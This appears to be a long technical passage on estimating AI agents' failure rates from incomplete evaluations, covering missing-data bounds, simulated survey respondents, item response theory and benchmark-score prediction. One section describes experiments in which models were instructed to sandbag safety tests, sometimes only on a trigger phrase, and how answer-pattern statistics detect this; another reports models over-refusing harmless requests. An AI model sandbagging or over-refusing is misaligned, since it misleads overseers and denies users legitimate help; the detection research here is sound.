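With p at 2% and r at 40%, the range is 0.8% to 60.8%. Its width, 60 percentage points, is the share of scenarios that nobody ran. If the scenarios are a sample from a wider population, sampling error would add further uncertainty.

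With a 1% limit, it is much easier to reject an agent using these bounds than to approve one. If the agent had failed 11 of the 400 runs, its overall failure rate would be at least 1.1%, and the assessor could reject it without considering the other 600. To approve it on the bounds alone, she could leave at most 10 of the 1,000 scenarios untested, and if she left 10, the agent would have to pass all the rest.

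An assessor who wants a narrower range has to assume something, and under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. Many possible assumptions are weaker than assuming that the missing answers look just like the observed ones. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) use assumptions of this intermediate strength in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*. Their example is a company whose customers often leave no satisfaction rating. The company still has the transcripts, so a language model can read each one and estimate how satisfied the customer was.

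Chen and colleagues assume only that, among customers who would give the same rating, the estimate is unrelated to whether they actually gave one. The estimates don't have to be accurate. Using them this way narrowed the range by about 89% in partly simulated experiments with real customer-service dialogues. Unlike prediction-powered inference, another way of combining predictions with measured answers, this method doesn't need the measured answers to come from a random subset.

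The 1,000 scenarios show why even a poor predictor can help. Suppose a language model reads every script and flags the ones it expects the agent to fail. Among the 400 that ran, it flags 6 of the 8 failures (75%) and 98 of the 392 passes (25%). Among the 600 others it flags 180, or 30%. If x is the failure rate in those 600, then

0.75x + 0.25(1 − x) = 0.30

and x is 10%. The model raised 98 false alarms and still led to the right rate. However, the 75% comes from only eight failures, and its 95% interval runs from 41% to 93%, which would put x anywhere from about 7% to 31%. The assumption could also be wrong. If the assessor skipped scenarios because they looked risky, and the language model flags whatever looks risky, the flags are connected with the skipping and the equation no longer holds.

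Economists often use a correction that James Heckman published in 1979. It fits one equation for whether a case is observed and another for its outcome, and allows the unexplained parts of the two to be correlated. Howe tried a modern version on simulated data in which a hidden factor strongly influenced both whether a case was observed and its outcome. Where data were scarce, standard 90% intervals contained the truth only 64% of the time. Reweighting the observed cases by their exact chance of being observed, a common fix, lowered this to 43% because it gave more weight to unrepresentative cases. Heckman's correction raised it to 89%.

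That success depended on an instrument, which is a variable that affects whether an answer is observed but not what the answer is. Without one, the same correction reached only 40%. Howe had no instrument for the public benchmark tables, and 8 of 13 attempts to fit the model to them failed. A bank's assessor might have one by accident, for example if scenarios were randomly split between two servers and one server crashed more often.

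### Testing the assumption against the decision

A sensitivity analysis measures how different the missing answers would have to be from the observed ones to change the decision.

| Failure rate in the 600 untested scenarios | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% |
| 0.33% | 1.0% |
| 2% (same as observed) | 2.0% |
| 7% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 6.8% |
| 100% | 60.8% |

Under the bank's 1% limit, the agent can pass only if it fails no more than 2 of the 600 long scenarios, or 0.33%. It would have to fail them one-sixth as often as the short ones, which is hard to believe, so the assessor can reject the agent without knowing its true failure rate. If the limit were 5%, the filled-in rate of 2% would suggest a pass, but the agent would exceed the limit if it failed more than 7% of the long scenarios. That is quite possible because they have about five times as many steps as the short ones, so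 the assessor should not approve the agent on this evidence.

Statisticians call the value at which the decision changes a tipping point. To find it in more complicated data, they often use delta adjustment, which fills in the answers as if they were missing at random and then shifts them by a fixed amount, delta. For yes-or-no outcomes, the shift multiplies the odds, so going from 2% to 7% multiplies the odds by about 3.7.

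Leacy, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation*, applied this to a survey in Zambia in which 31.8% of adults had no HIV test result. People who already know they are positive have a reason to refuse. Among men, 42% of those who said they were positive refused the test, compared with 29% of those who said they were negative. The estimated share of adults with HIV depended on how the researchers treated the missing results:

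| Treatment of missing results | Share with HIV |
|---|---|
| All negative | 11.7% |
| Left out | 17.1% |
| Imputed from age and region | 17.4% |
| Imputed from many characteristics and self-reported status | 18.1% |
| The same, with the odds multiplied by 5 | 24.9% |
| All positive | 43.5% |

Adding 18 more health and household characteristics to age, region and tuberculosis status barely changed the estimate, while adding self-reported HIV status raised it by more than half a percentage point. The choice of delta still affected the estimate far more than the choice of imputation model. Leacy and colleagues chose delta using a study in Malawi that had tested the same people repeatedly, and they varied it by group. When they multiplied the odds of HIV by 5 only for people who had reported a negative result or refused to disclose one, the estimate was 21.3%.

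The bias from missing answers also depends on what share of them is missing. van Buuren's *3.8 Nonignorable missing data* gives an example where people with low blood pressure are much more likely to have no reading. The missing readings average 138.6 and the observed ones 151.6, but the observed average is only 1.6 above the true one because only 12% of readings are missing. If 60% were missing, the same difference would bias the observed average much more.

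The US National Research Council recommends that every clinical trial report a sensitivity analysis. Van Buuren agrees in part, but objects to running one for its own sake. An assumption like "everyone who left the study died" can overturn almost any result even if it is very unlikely, and he prefers a careful imputation model to a sensitivity analysis built on arbitrary values. The assessor can often get evidence about which values are plausible by running some of the scenarios she had planned to skip. If those scenarios fail 10% of the time, a random sample of 30 would include at least one failure 96% of the time.

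## Language models answering surveys in place of people

A simulated respondent, a language model answering in a person's place, can also supply a missing survey answer. Market researchers already use panels of them. The bank's assessor might also want simulated customers to talk to the agent and simulated experts to judge its replies. Both uses depend on how closely the simulated answers match those of real people.

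### How to build a simulated respondent

The cheapest method is a demographic prompt. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave models an American's age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party, and asked how "this specific person" would answer a question. One version of the prompt asked for a single answer, and another asked for the probability of each option.

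A digital twin is a language model whose prompt includes a person's own past answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the model each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning and money. Answering them had taken each person almost two and a half hours.

Researchers can instead give the model a person's life story, collected in an interview. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours. They put the transcripts, which averaged 6,500 words, into the prompt.

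Fine-tuning trains the model further on real survey answers. It needs answers from many people, ideally to the same question the researcher wants to predict answers to.

### The first results and the first objections

In 2023, Argyle and colleagues popularized using language models in place of survey respondents. They gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in a US election survey, and the overall correlation between simulated and human answers was 0.90 to 0.94. But *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) points out that the correlation in the 2020 data was only about 0.02 for political independents, who lack a party label, which is a good predictor of a person's vote.

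Tigre and Souto also summarise two early criticisms. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback gave opinions closest to those of liberal, educated, well-off and non-religious Americans. In 2024 Bisbee and colleagues estimated how personal characteristics relate to political opinions, first from real answers and then from simulated ones. The two sets of estimates differed significantly in 48% of cases, and in 32% of those the simulated answers reversed the direction of the relationship.

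### How well they predict individuals

Peng and colleagues invited back the people their twins were modeled on for 19 new studies, on subjects from sharing news to hiring algorithms, and compared each person's answers with the twin's on 164 outcomes. They defined accuracy as one minus the average error, measured as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833.

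| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 past answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The past answers did not make the twins significantly more accurate than demographics did (the difference was 0.002). They did improve the correlation, which depends on whether the twins put people in the right order. Suppose two people of the same age, sex and background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A demographic prompt might give both of them a 3, while their twins answer 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point for each person, but only the twins' answers show which person feels less in control.

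The twins' average answer to a question was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human average. Peng and colleagues calculate that a survey of about ten real people would come roughly as close.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng compared four models with a lookup table of the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model only matched it. On 16 questions from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries, the table was right 38.8% of the time and the models between 17% and 28%.

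The table had one advantage over the models because it was built from other people's answers to the same questions, which the models were not given. A team needs some real answers to build such a table, but once it has them, it gains little by using a demographic prompt to predict individuals' answers.

### Where the simulated answers go wrong

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) gives the most detailed list of faults. The researchers used a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. They had 37 models answer the same questions in the role of 100 of those employees, based on 11 facts about each one.

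Simulated people are too alike. The twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and in the typical model's Lithuanian answers the standard deviation was only about half the human one. Part of the cause is the best-guess problem that also affects imputation. If Y is a person's answer and X is what the predictor knows about the person, then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

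The first term on the right is the variation between people with different descriptions, and the second is the variation among people with the same description. A predictor that gives each person the average answer for their description loses the second term. Conventional statistical models do this too. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) trained several on real European attitudes to AI, and the models' predictions had about half the human standard deviation. But more variation isn't always better. On general attitudes to AI, Grok 4.1 Fast's answers varied a third more than real people's and had the largest prediction error of the four language models.

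Language models' simulated survey answers vary too little within demographic groups and too much between them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. On whether government should provide for people, answers differed between education levels by less than 5 percentage points in reality and by 74 in the simulation. Anyone using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find the group with the strongest opinion would have picked the wrong one in half of the American cases and 72% of the international ones.

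The lack of variation may explain some of this exaggeration. Suppose two groups average 5.4 and 5.6 on a ten-point scale, and every simulated member gives the group's average, rounded. Everyone in the first group then answers 5 and everyone in the second answers 6, so the share answering above 5 is 0% in one group and 100% in the other. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared average answers instead of shares and found much less exaggeration. Changing a profile between manager and non-manager moved the simulated answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, compared with a real difference of 0.46.

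Models also avoid the ends of the scale. In the Lithuanian survey, they chose the extreme options 22 percentage points less often than the employees did and the midpoint 17 points more often, even though the prompt included an instruction to use the full range. A bank that used models to estimate how many customers would be "very dissatisfied" would get too low a number.

Relationships between simulated answers are often too strong, and some don't exist in the human data. Among the employees surveyed, a better attitude to change went with more engagement at work, which in turn went with better performance. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė estimated this indirect effect at 0.16 for the employees and 0.42 for the typical model. They also tested seven indirect effects that were not significant in the human data, and four of them were significant in the models' pooled answers.

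These errors can carry over into anything built on the data. The same researchers used each model's simulated employees to fit a regression that predicts performance from attitudes and engagement, then tested it on real employees. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for guessing the average every time, and negative for anything worse. A regression fitted to real employees scored 0.28, while those fitted to simulated employees averaged −0.14. Four of the 37 models matched the human figure, but they would have been hard to pick out beforehand, since the model whose answers were most human-like overall scored −0.24.

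Small changes to the prompt alter the answers. When Chen, Zhu and Zheng reversed the order of the options, two Claude models changed about 10% of their answers to the American questions and 14% to 23% of their answers to the international ones. Repeating the American prompts unchanged altered only 1% to 3% of the answers. Translating the Lithuanian questionnaire into English moved the average answer to a question by 0.26 points, about five times as much as running it again.

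### Why a matching average can hide these errors

Suppose that the bank wants to know how many customers would ignore a fraud warning, and that half of its customers are under 40.

| Would ignore the warning | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50% | 90% |
| 40 and over | 50% | 10% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

The overall figure is exactly right, but the figure for each group is wrong by 40 points. Overall figures can also be right despite the other faults. If every simulated customer answers 3 on a five-point scale, the average is the same as for real customers whose answers are spread evenly from 1 to 5. The averages for two questions don't measure how the answers are related. A reworded prompt may change which simulated customers say yes without changing how many do.

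Tigre and Souto give an example of errors in opposite directions. Falcon-40B, an older model, rated the Democratic Party from 0 to 100. Its ratings were 19 points too low when it answered as Democrats and 3 points too high when it answered as Republicans.

Even matching the full spread of answers is not enough for a model to replace people in a survey. When Chen, Zhu and Zheng asked models for probabilities instead of single answers, the combined American results came very close to the real distribution, but the models still exaggerated the differences between groups and did not beat the lookup table.

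### Where simulation works best

Park and colleagues have the strongest results for individuals. They used Claude Opus 5.5 for their main simulations and tested these on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, withholding each person's own answer to the question.

| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic prompt | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
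| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model fine-tuned on other people's answers, with interview and survey | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

People repeated their own answers only 79.5% of the time, so 72.8% is close to the best anyone could expect. Peng and colleagues' twins did much worse, probably in part because the new studies had less in common with the material in the prompt. Park and colleagues removed questions that duplicated the interview, but the transcripts still stated the answer to about one question in ten. For about another four in ten, they gave some basis for inferring the answer.

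The advantage in predicting opinions did not extend to choices with money at stake. In five economic games, simulations given the interview and survey answers had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. The simulated players behaved too much like people who calculate how to earn the most.

Defenders also point to treatment effects, the differences that interventions, such as a new wording of a message, make to the average answer. A simulated effect can be right even if the simulated answers are wrong, because an error that shifts the treated and untreated groups equally cancels out. Across five published experiments, Park and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effects, but the simulated effects were typically 4.9 times too large. The sample an experiment needs shrinks with the square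 of the expected effect, so a researcher who used the simulated effects to choose a sample size would recruit only about 1/24 of the people needed.

Five experiments are also too few to settle the question. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) correctly predicted the direction of effects in three foreign-policy experiments. They recommend using simulation to choose which treatments to test on people. This seems sensible, since a wrong choice wastes one experiment and the results of that experiment would show the mistake.

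Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found only a weak relation between how realistic a language model's survey answers were and how accurate the treatment effects estimated from them were. Choosing the model or prompt with the most realistic answers sometimes made the estimates worse. The mismatch between realism and accuracy was larger for behaviour than for attitudes.

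Fine-tuning helps most when the question is familiar. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports that it brought simulated answer distributions 32% to 46% closer to human ones than the best alternatives did, and that the improvement carried over to new groups and new surveys. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) found answers harder to predict for new questions than for new countries. Accuracy also depends on the information about each person. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned their smaller model on demographics alone, it was right only 62.2% of the time.

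Human answers may be more useful for correcting simulated survey answers than for training the model that produces them. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2026), simulated answers alone had a bias of 24% to 86%, and correcting them with human answers reduced it to below 5%. Even with this correction, the simulation added no more information than enlarging the human sample by 14% would have.

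### When to trust, correct or abandon a panel

Tigre and Souto propose a series of checks, starting with the cheapest.

1. Compare the simulated panel's profiles with the population of interest. If weighting the panel to match leaves it worth less than 1% of its nominal size, abandon it.
2. Have several models simulate the same groups, and compare how they rank them. If the rank correlation between any two models is below 0.5, abandon the panel.
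3. Survey a small number of real people, and calculate a slope for each group:

β = Cov(real, simulated) / Var(simulated)

A slope of 1 means that when one simulated answer is a point higher than another, the matching real answer is also a point higher on average. Tigre and Souto would discard the simulated answers for any group whose slope is below 0.5, above 1.5, or opposite in sign to the overall slope. In their example, a company surveys 200 real customers about a new cleaning product. The slope is 1.12 for urban women aged 25 to 34, so the company can trust their simulated answers. It is 0.73 for suburban men aged 35 to 44, whose simulated answers need correcting, and 0.48 for rural women over 55, for whom the company should use only the real survey.

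The thresholds are rules of thumb, and 200 people divided among several groups are too few to tell 0.48 from 0.5. Like a correlation, the slope does not detect a constant error, so an assessor who needs an actual rate should also compare the predicted and actual averages.

Agreement between models can also be misleading, because models share errors. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė averaged the answers of all 37 models, and the result was less human-like than any single model's answers. The second check can therefore be used to reject a panel but not to approve one.

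To correct a panel, Tigre and Souto's method needs more than a few real answers. It also needs a list of everyone the company invited, a record of who replied, and any missing answers to be missing at random. They tested the method by hiding some of the real answers in complete surveys. When the hidden answers were missing not at random, the method's 95% intervals contained the truth at most 4.2% of the time.

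Real answers are hardest to get from people whom interviewers struggle to reach. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, notes that in a crisis these are often the people whose needs are most important to understand. It helped develop SimulacraBench, a competition that NeurIPS (2026), a machine-learning conference, accepted for this year's programme. According to the UN Innovation Network's *SimulacraBench Competition* (2026), the competition compares entrants' simulations of hard-to-reach populations with unreleased data from UNHCR, UNICEF and the World Bank. Models should not have seen those answers in training, which is an improvement on tests that use public surveys. But the data still come from people who responded, so the competition has the same selection problem as the studies of human proxies.

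### Simulated customers and experts in an AI assessment

If simulated customers talk to the bank's agent, only the customers are predicted. The agent really runs, so its replies are still measured answers. The assessor should expect too few confused or extreme customers. Peng and colleagues found that twins tended to show perfect knowledge where the real people made mistakes, so an agent might do well with them and then fail with a customer who misunderstands a fee. Simulated customers are useful for finding faults because any failure they provoke is a real failure. But the assessor can't use the agent's failure rate with them to estimate its rate with real customers without checking it against real conversations.

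Simulated experts need more caution because these studies simulated employees and the general public, so they don't measure how well a model imitates a specialist. The Lithuanian result on averaging suggests that five models playing five experts provide much less than five independent opinions. Simulated opinions about AI are also unreliable, and the errors don't always go in the same direction. Peng and colleagues' twins accepted hiring algorithms more readily than the people they represented. In D'Ecclesiis and colleagues' survey, all four language models underestimated how favourably Europeans viewed AI in the workplace, by 0.26 to 0.69 points on a four-point scale.

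None of this shows how well a language model can predict another AI system. A person's answers depend on life experience that the prompt mostly leaves out, whereas the bank can give a predictor the agent's instructions and logs of its past behaviour. The Lithuanian survey gives little support for the idea that two language models resemble each other more than either resembles a person. On its similarity score, the models matched each other at 0.73 on average, and the typical model matched the humans at 0.71. People may also find it hard to predict AI systems. When Peng and colleagues asked human experts to predict how the digital twins would behave, the experts generally failed.

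## Inferring a system's score from other systems and other tests

When a new AI system arrives, people have usually already tested many others. Suppose 40 earlier agents, called the source systems, have each run all 10,000 of the bank's scenarios. Their results show which scenarios are hard and which groups of scenarios the same agents tend to fail. The assessor can run the new agent on 300 scenarios and use these patterns to infer its results on the other 9,700.

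The two main methods both use a few numbers to describe a system. Item response theory uses answers to individual items, while matrix completion can also use total test scores.

### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where two pupils may sit different questions and still need comparable marks. It gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each item a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. The chance that a system passes an item is

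P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Ability and difficulty share one scale, on which an average system is at 0 and most systems are between −2 and 2. A system whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing it. An item's discrimination determines how steeply that chance rises with ability.

For example, suppose a caller claims to be a customer's accountant and asks the bank's agent for a transfer. If this scenario has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 1.5, an agent with an ability of 1.5 has an 82% chance of handling it correctly, an agent at 0.5 has a 50% chance, and an agent at −0.5 has an 18% chance. With a discrimination of 0.5, the chances would be 62%, 50% and 38%, so the result would separate the three agents much less.

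To predict a new system's score, the assessor takes three steps:

1. Collect the source systems' answers to every item, and find the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit the recorded passes and failures.
2. Run the new system on a few items. Keep the items' numbers fixed, and find the ability that best fits its answers.
3. Use the formula to calculate its chance of passing each item it has not run. The average of those chances is the predicted score on those items.

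The formula also helps in choosing which items to run. An item's information, which measures how much its result narrows down the ability estimate, is a²P(1 − P). The accountant scenario has an information of 0.56 for an agent with an ability of 0.5, but only 0.02 for an agent with an ability of 3.5, which would pass it 99% of the time. An adaptive test runs the most informative item for the current ability estimate, updates the estimate, and repeats.

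### What eight safety benchmarks measure

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study involving the UK's AI Security Institute, fitted this formula to results from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. "Ability" here means a model's tendency to give the answer that the benchmark rewards. Depending on the benchmark, that means refusing a harmful request, answering a harmless one that looks harmful, or telling the truth.

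About ten adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate a model's full score on several benchmarks, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues report savings of at least 80% in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, but only on benchmarks where a short test can closely reproduce the full ranking of models.

A short test of one benchmark can't replace the other seven, because the eight benchmarks measure more than one quality. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for hidden factors behind the abilities of the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained only 47% of the variation between models. Three factors, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

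Models that scored higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests, tended to score lower on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether it answers harmless ones (the correlations were between −0.67 and −0.77). A bank that chose the agent with the best refusal score might therefore get one that refuses customers' harmless requests. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.

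A benchmark's label is also a poor guide to which other benchmarks it resembles. HarmBench, AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer all test whether a model refuses harmful requests, but each belongs to a different factor. Do-Not-Answer shares a factor with TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

Two features of the study limit what an assessor can conclude from it. First, the researchers fitted the formula to a random three quarters of the models and checked their short tests on the rest, so the new models were of the same kind as the old ones. Second, 192 models is a small sample for this method. When the researchers fitted the basic formula separately to two halves of the models, the 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. Assuming in advance that extreme values are rare raised this to 68%. The bank's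 40 agents would provide even less evidence about each scenario.

### Detecting a changed or underperforming model

Item response theory can also help detect suspicious patterns of answers. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of passing an easy scenario and a 5% chance of passing a hard one. It has a 90% chance of passing the easy one and failing the hard one, and a 0.25% chance of the reverse. Both patterns give a score of one out of two, but the second is 361 times less likely. A person-fit statistic measures how improbable a system's whole set of answers is, given its estimated ability.

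Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on models they had made "sandbag", or underperform because of the test. They told each model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some versions, the instruction applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The person-fit statistic flagged at least 80% of these selective cases, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models.

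That false-alarm rate matters if few systems sandbag. If 10 of 1,000 systems sandbag selectively, an auditor would catch about 8 and wrongly flag about 99, so a flag is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish that a system is sandbagging. The models in the study were following a simple instruction, and a system that chose its own answers to look normal could be harder to catch.

A model that becomes more cautious on every item looks like a safer model and produces no odd pattern, so the auditor needs an earlier estimate of the model's ability to detect the change. If the company behind an online service swaps in another model with the same ability, the auditor also has to compare individual answers with ones collected earlier from the model the company claims to be running. The bank could save its agent's answers to a fixed set of scenarios and compare them with new answers after each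 software update.

### Matrix completion

Matrix completion estimates the missing scores in a table that has a row for each system, a column for each test, and many empty cells. It assumes that a few hidden factors explain most of the differences between systems. Each system and each test gets a number for each factor. Multiplying the system's number by the test's number for each factor, then adding up the products, gives an estimate for any cell.

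Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) built a predictor of this kind, BenchPress, in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They gathered published scores from developers' announcements, technical documents and public leaderboards. After removing models and benchmarks with too few scores, they had a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores in 2,604 of its 11,172 cells (23.3%).

Two factors predicted hidden scores better than any other number tested. The first tracks general capability, with the newest and strongest models at the top. The second separates kinds of task, with coding and long documents towards one end and competition mathematics and web search towards the other.

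BenchPress fills an empty cell in four steps:

1. It converts each percentage score s to log(s / (100 − s)). On this scale, going from 98% to 99% is a much bigger step than going from 50% to 51%, which is reasonable because it halves the errors.
2. It subtracts each benchmark's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that all benchmarks have the same scale.
3. It estimates the cell as the model's average on this scale plus u₁v₁ + u₂v₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the model's two factor numbers and v₁ and v₂ are the benchmark's.
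4. It reverses steps 2 and 1 to turn the estimate back into a percentage.

The software starts with random values for the factor numbers. It holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed and solves for the models' numbers, then does the reverse, and repeats both steps until the estimates fit the known scores. A penalty on large values stops a model with few known scores from getting extreme numbers.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a model's average after step 2 is 1.0, its factor numbers are 0.5 and −0.4, and the benchmark's are 0.6 and 0.5. Step 3 gives 1.0 + 0.30 − 0.20 = 1.10 for that cell. If the benchmark's converted scores have an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8, reversing step 2 gives 0.4 + 0.8 × 1.10 = 1.28. Reversing step 1 gives a predicted score of 78%.

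### How accurate BenchPress is

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and had BenchPress predict them. The median error was 4.6 percentage points, compared with about 10 for a guess based only on the benchmark's average. When two models' true scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, the completed table had them in the right order 92% of the time. In an August 2026 update of the table with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error was 4.4 points.

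A median error of 4.6 points is small enough for deciding which benchmarks to run in full, but far too large for the bank's 1% limit. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a second model to estimate which predictions were reliable. For the fifth of predictions it rated most reliable, the median error was 1.8 points, which is still above the bank's limit.

The error was measured only by hiding published scores and predicting them. Developers choose which scores to publish, so scores are probably not missing at random. The error on the 8,568 empty cells could therefore be larger, and this method can't measure by how much.

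Scores are harder to predict for a newly released model, because the table contains nothing about it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this case on 27 models. For each one, they revealed some of its scores and predicted the others using only data from models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

Those figures overstate the predictions' accuracy because the calculation counts each revealed score as a prediction with no error. If a model has 25 published scores and 10 are revealed, ten of its 25 errors are zero, and the median is the third smallest of the 15 real errors. With five revealed, the median is the eighth smallest of the 20 real errors. The typical error on a score that BenchPress actually had to predict must therefore be larger than 4.83 points.

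### How many of the benchmarks measure safety

Of the 133 benchmarks, only the safety part of OLMES, a collection of tests for language models, is specifically about safety. TruthfulQA could count as a second, since the AI Security Institute's safety study includes it, though Zeng and Papailiopoulos list it under factuality. CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, measures a dangerous skill but not whether a model would misuse it.

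The OLMES safety test is also the hardest to infer from another benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos paired each benchmark with the one it correlated with most strongly. The median correlation across these pairs was 0.97. The safety test had the lowest, 0.62, with HumanEval, a test of programming.

One benchmark is not enough to prove that safety scores are generally hard to infer from capability scores, but the AI Security Institute's study also suggests they are. In the parts of the BenchPress table with no empty cells, a single factor explained 78% to 90% of the variation between models, while the best single factor for the eight safety benchmarks explained 47%. An assessor who wants to fill in missing safety scores therefore needs a table with many safety tests, but the large public tables mostly contain capability scores.

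### When the new system is stronger than the old ones

Predictions are most useful for the newest systems, which may be better than everything in the table. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. Each method had the target system's answers to only 50 items and estimated that system's score on the whole benchmark. The simplest method averaged the target's scores on 50 randomly chosen items.

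The first comparison used a random 75% of the models as source systems and the other 25% as targets. The second used the weakest 50% as source systems and the strongest 30% as targets, so it tests extrapolation to stronger models. The table gives average errors in percentage points for some of the methods.

| Method | Similar targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 200 items |
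|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Matrix completion | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Item response theory | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Item response theory with clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |

With similar targets, nearly every method beat the random sample. A plain regression did better than methods that choose which items to run, so most of the benefit came from learning how the sampled items relate to the full score. With stronger targets, the only method that beat the random sample on average was an estimator that uses predictions only to adjust the average of real answers.

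Running more items reduced the errors, but not enough to make the methods accurate. At 200 items, the random sample was off by 2 points and the regression by 11. More data reduces sampling error, but the regression relied on a relationship that didn't hold for stronger models.

Prediction can save more than half of the runs if the source systems resemble the target. In Zhang and colleagues' averages, regression on 50 items had an error of 2.9 points, while a random sample of 100 items had an error of 3.3. They also state that a random sample twice as large beats all the other methods, even with similar targets, but these averages don't support that.

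In May 2026, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao repeated the comparison with newer methods in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*. They used 30 source systems and ran each target on 10% of a benchmark's items. When the targets resembled the source systems, their best method had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 2.8 for a random sample. When the source systems came from the weakest half and the targets from the strongest 30%, the method's error rose to 10.5 points, compared with 3.1 for the random sample.

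Rankings also became less accurate, although ranking is usually the easiest use of a prediction. Bowyer and colleagues' best method misordered about 8% of pairs when the targets were similar and about 24% when they were stronger. The random sample misordered about 12% in both cases. Because Bowyer and colleagues used results that Zhang and colleagues had already processed, their study confirms the finding for new methods but not for new data.

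### Why similarity matters

Suppose a benchmark has 500 easy items and 500 hard ones. The source systems pass between 40% and 100% of the easy items and none of the hard ones, so their overall scores range from 20% to 50%. A new system passes all the easy items and 80% of the hard ones, for a true score of 90%. The assessor runs it on 25 easy and 25 hard items, and it passes 45 of the 50.

The plain average is 90%, which is correct. A regression fitted to the source systems predicts 50%. Results on the hard items never varied among those systems, so the regression gives no weight to the 20 hard items that the new system passed. Item response theory is less rigid, because passing a hard item raises a system's estimated ability if some source systems passed that item and others failed it. This probably explains why the errors of item response theory grew much less.

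The same problem is more worrying in safety tests. Before fitting their formula, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items that all the models had answered alike. These items don't distinguish past models from one another, but a safety assessor wants to find any new model that fails one. An assessor who uses past results to shorten a safety test should therefore include a random sample of the items that every earlier model passed.

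Zhang and colleagues measured similarity by how often two systems pass and fail the same items. They corrected for chance agreement with the same formula as kappa, which researchers use to compare patients with their surrogates:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two systems pass shares p and q of the items, their expected agreement by chance is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For each target, Zhang and colleagues averaged the similarity over all source systems. Targets with lower similarity had larger errors under almost every method except random sampling, but the relationship was far from perfect. For regression on a random sample, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks.

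Two agents can have the same score and a similarity near zero. Suppose each fails 3 of the bank's 300 scenarios, so that they would agree on 98.02% of scenarios by chance. If they fail the same three, their observed agreement is 100% and their similarity is 1. If they have no failures in common, they still agree on 98% of scenarios, but their similarity is about −0.01, and an engineer who used the first agent's failures to predict the second's would find none of them.

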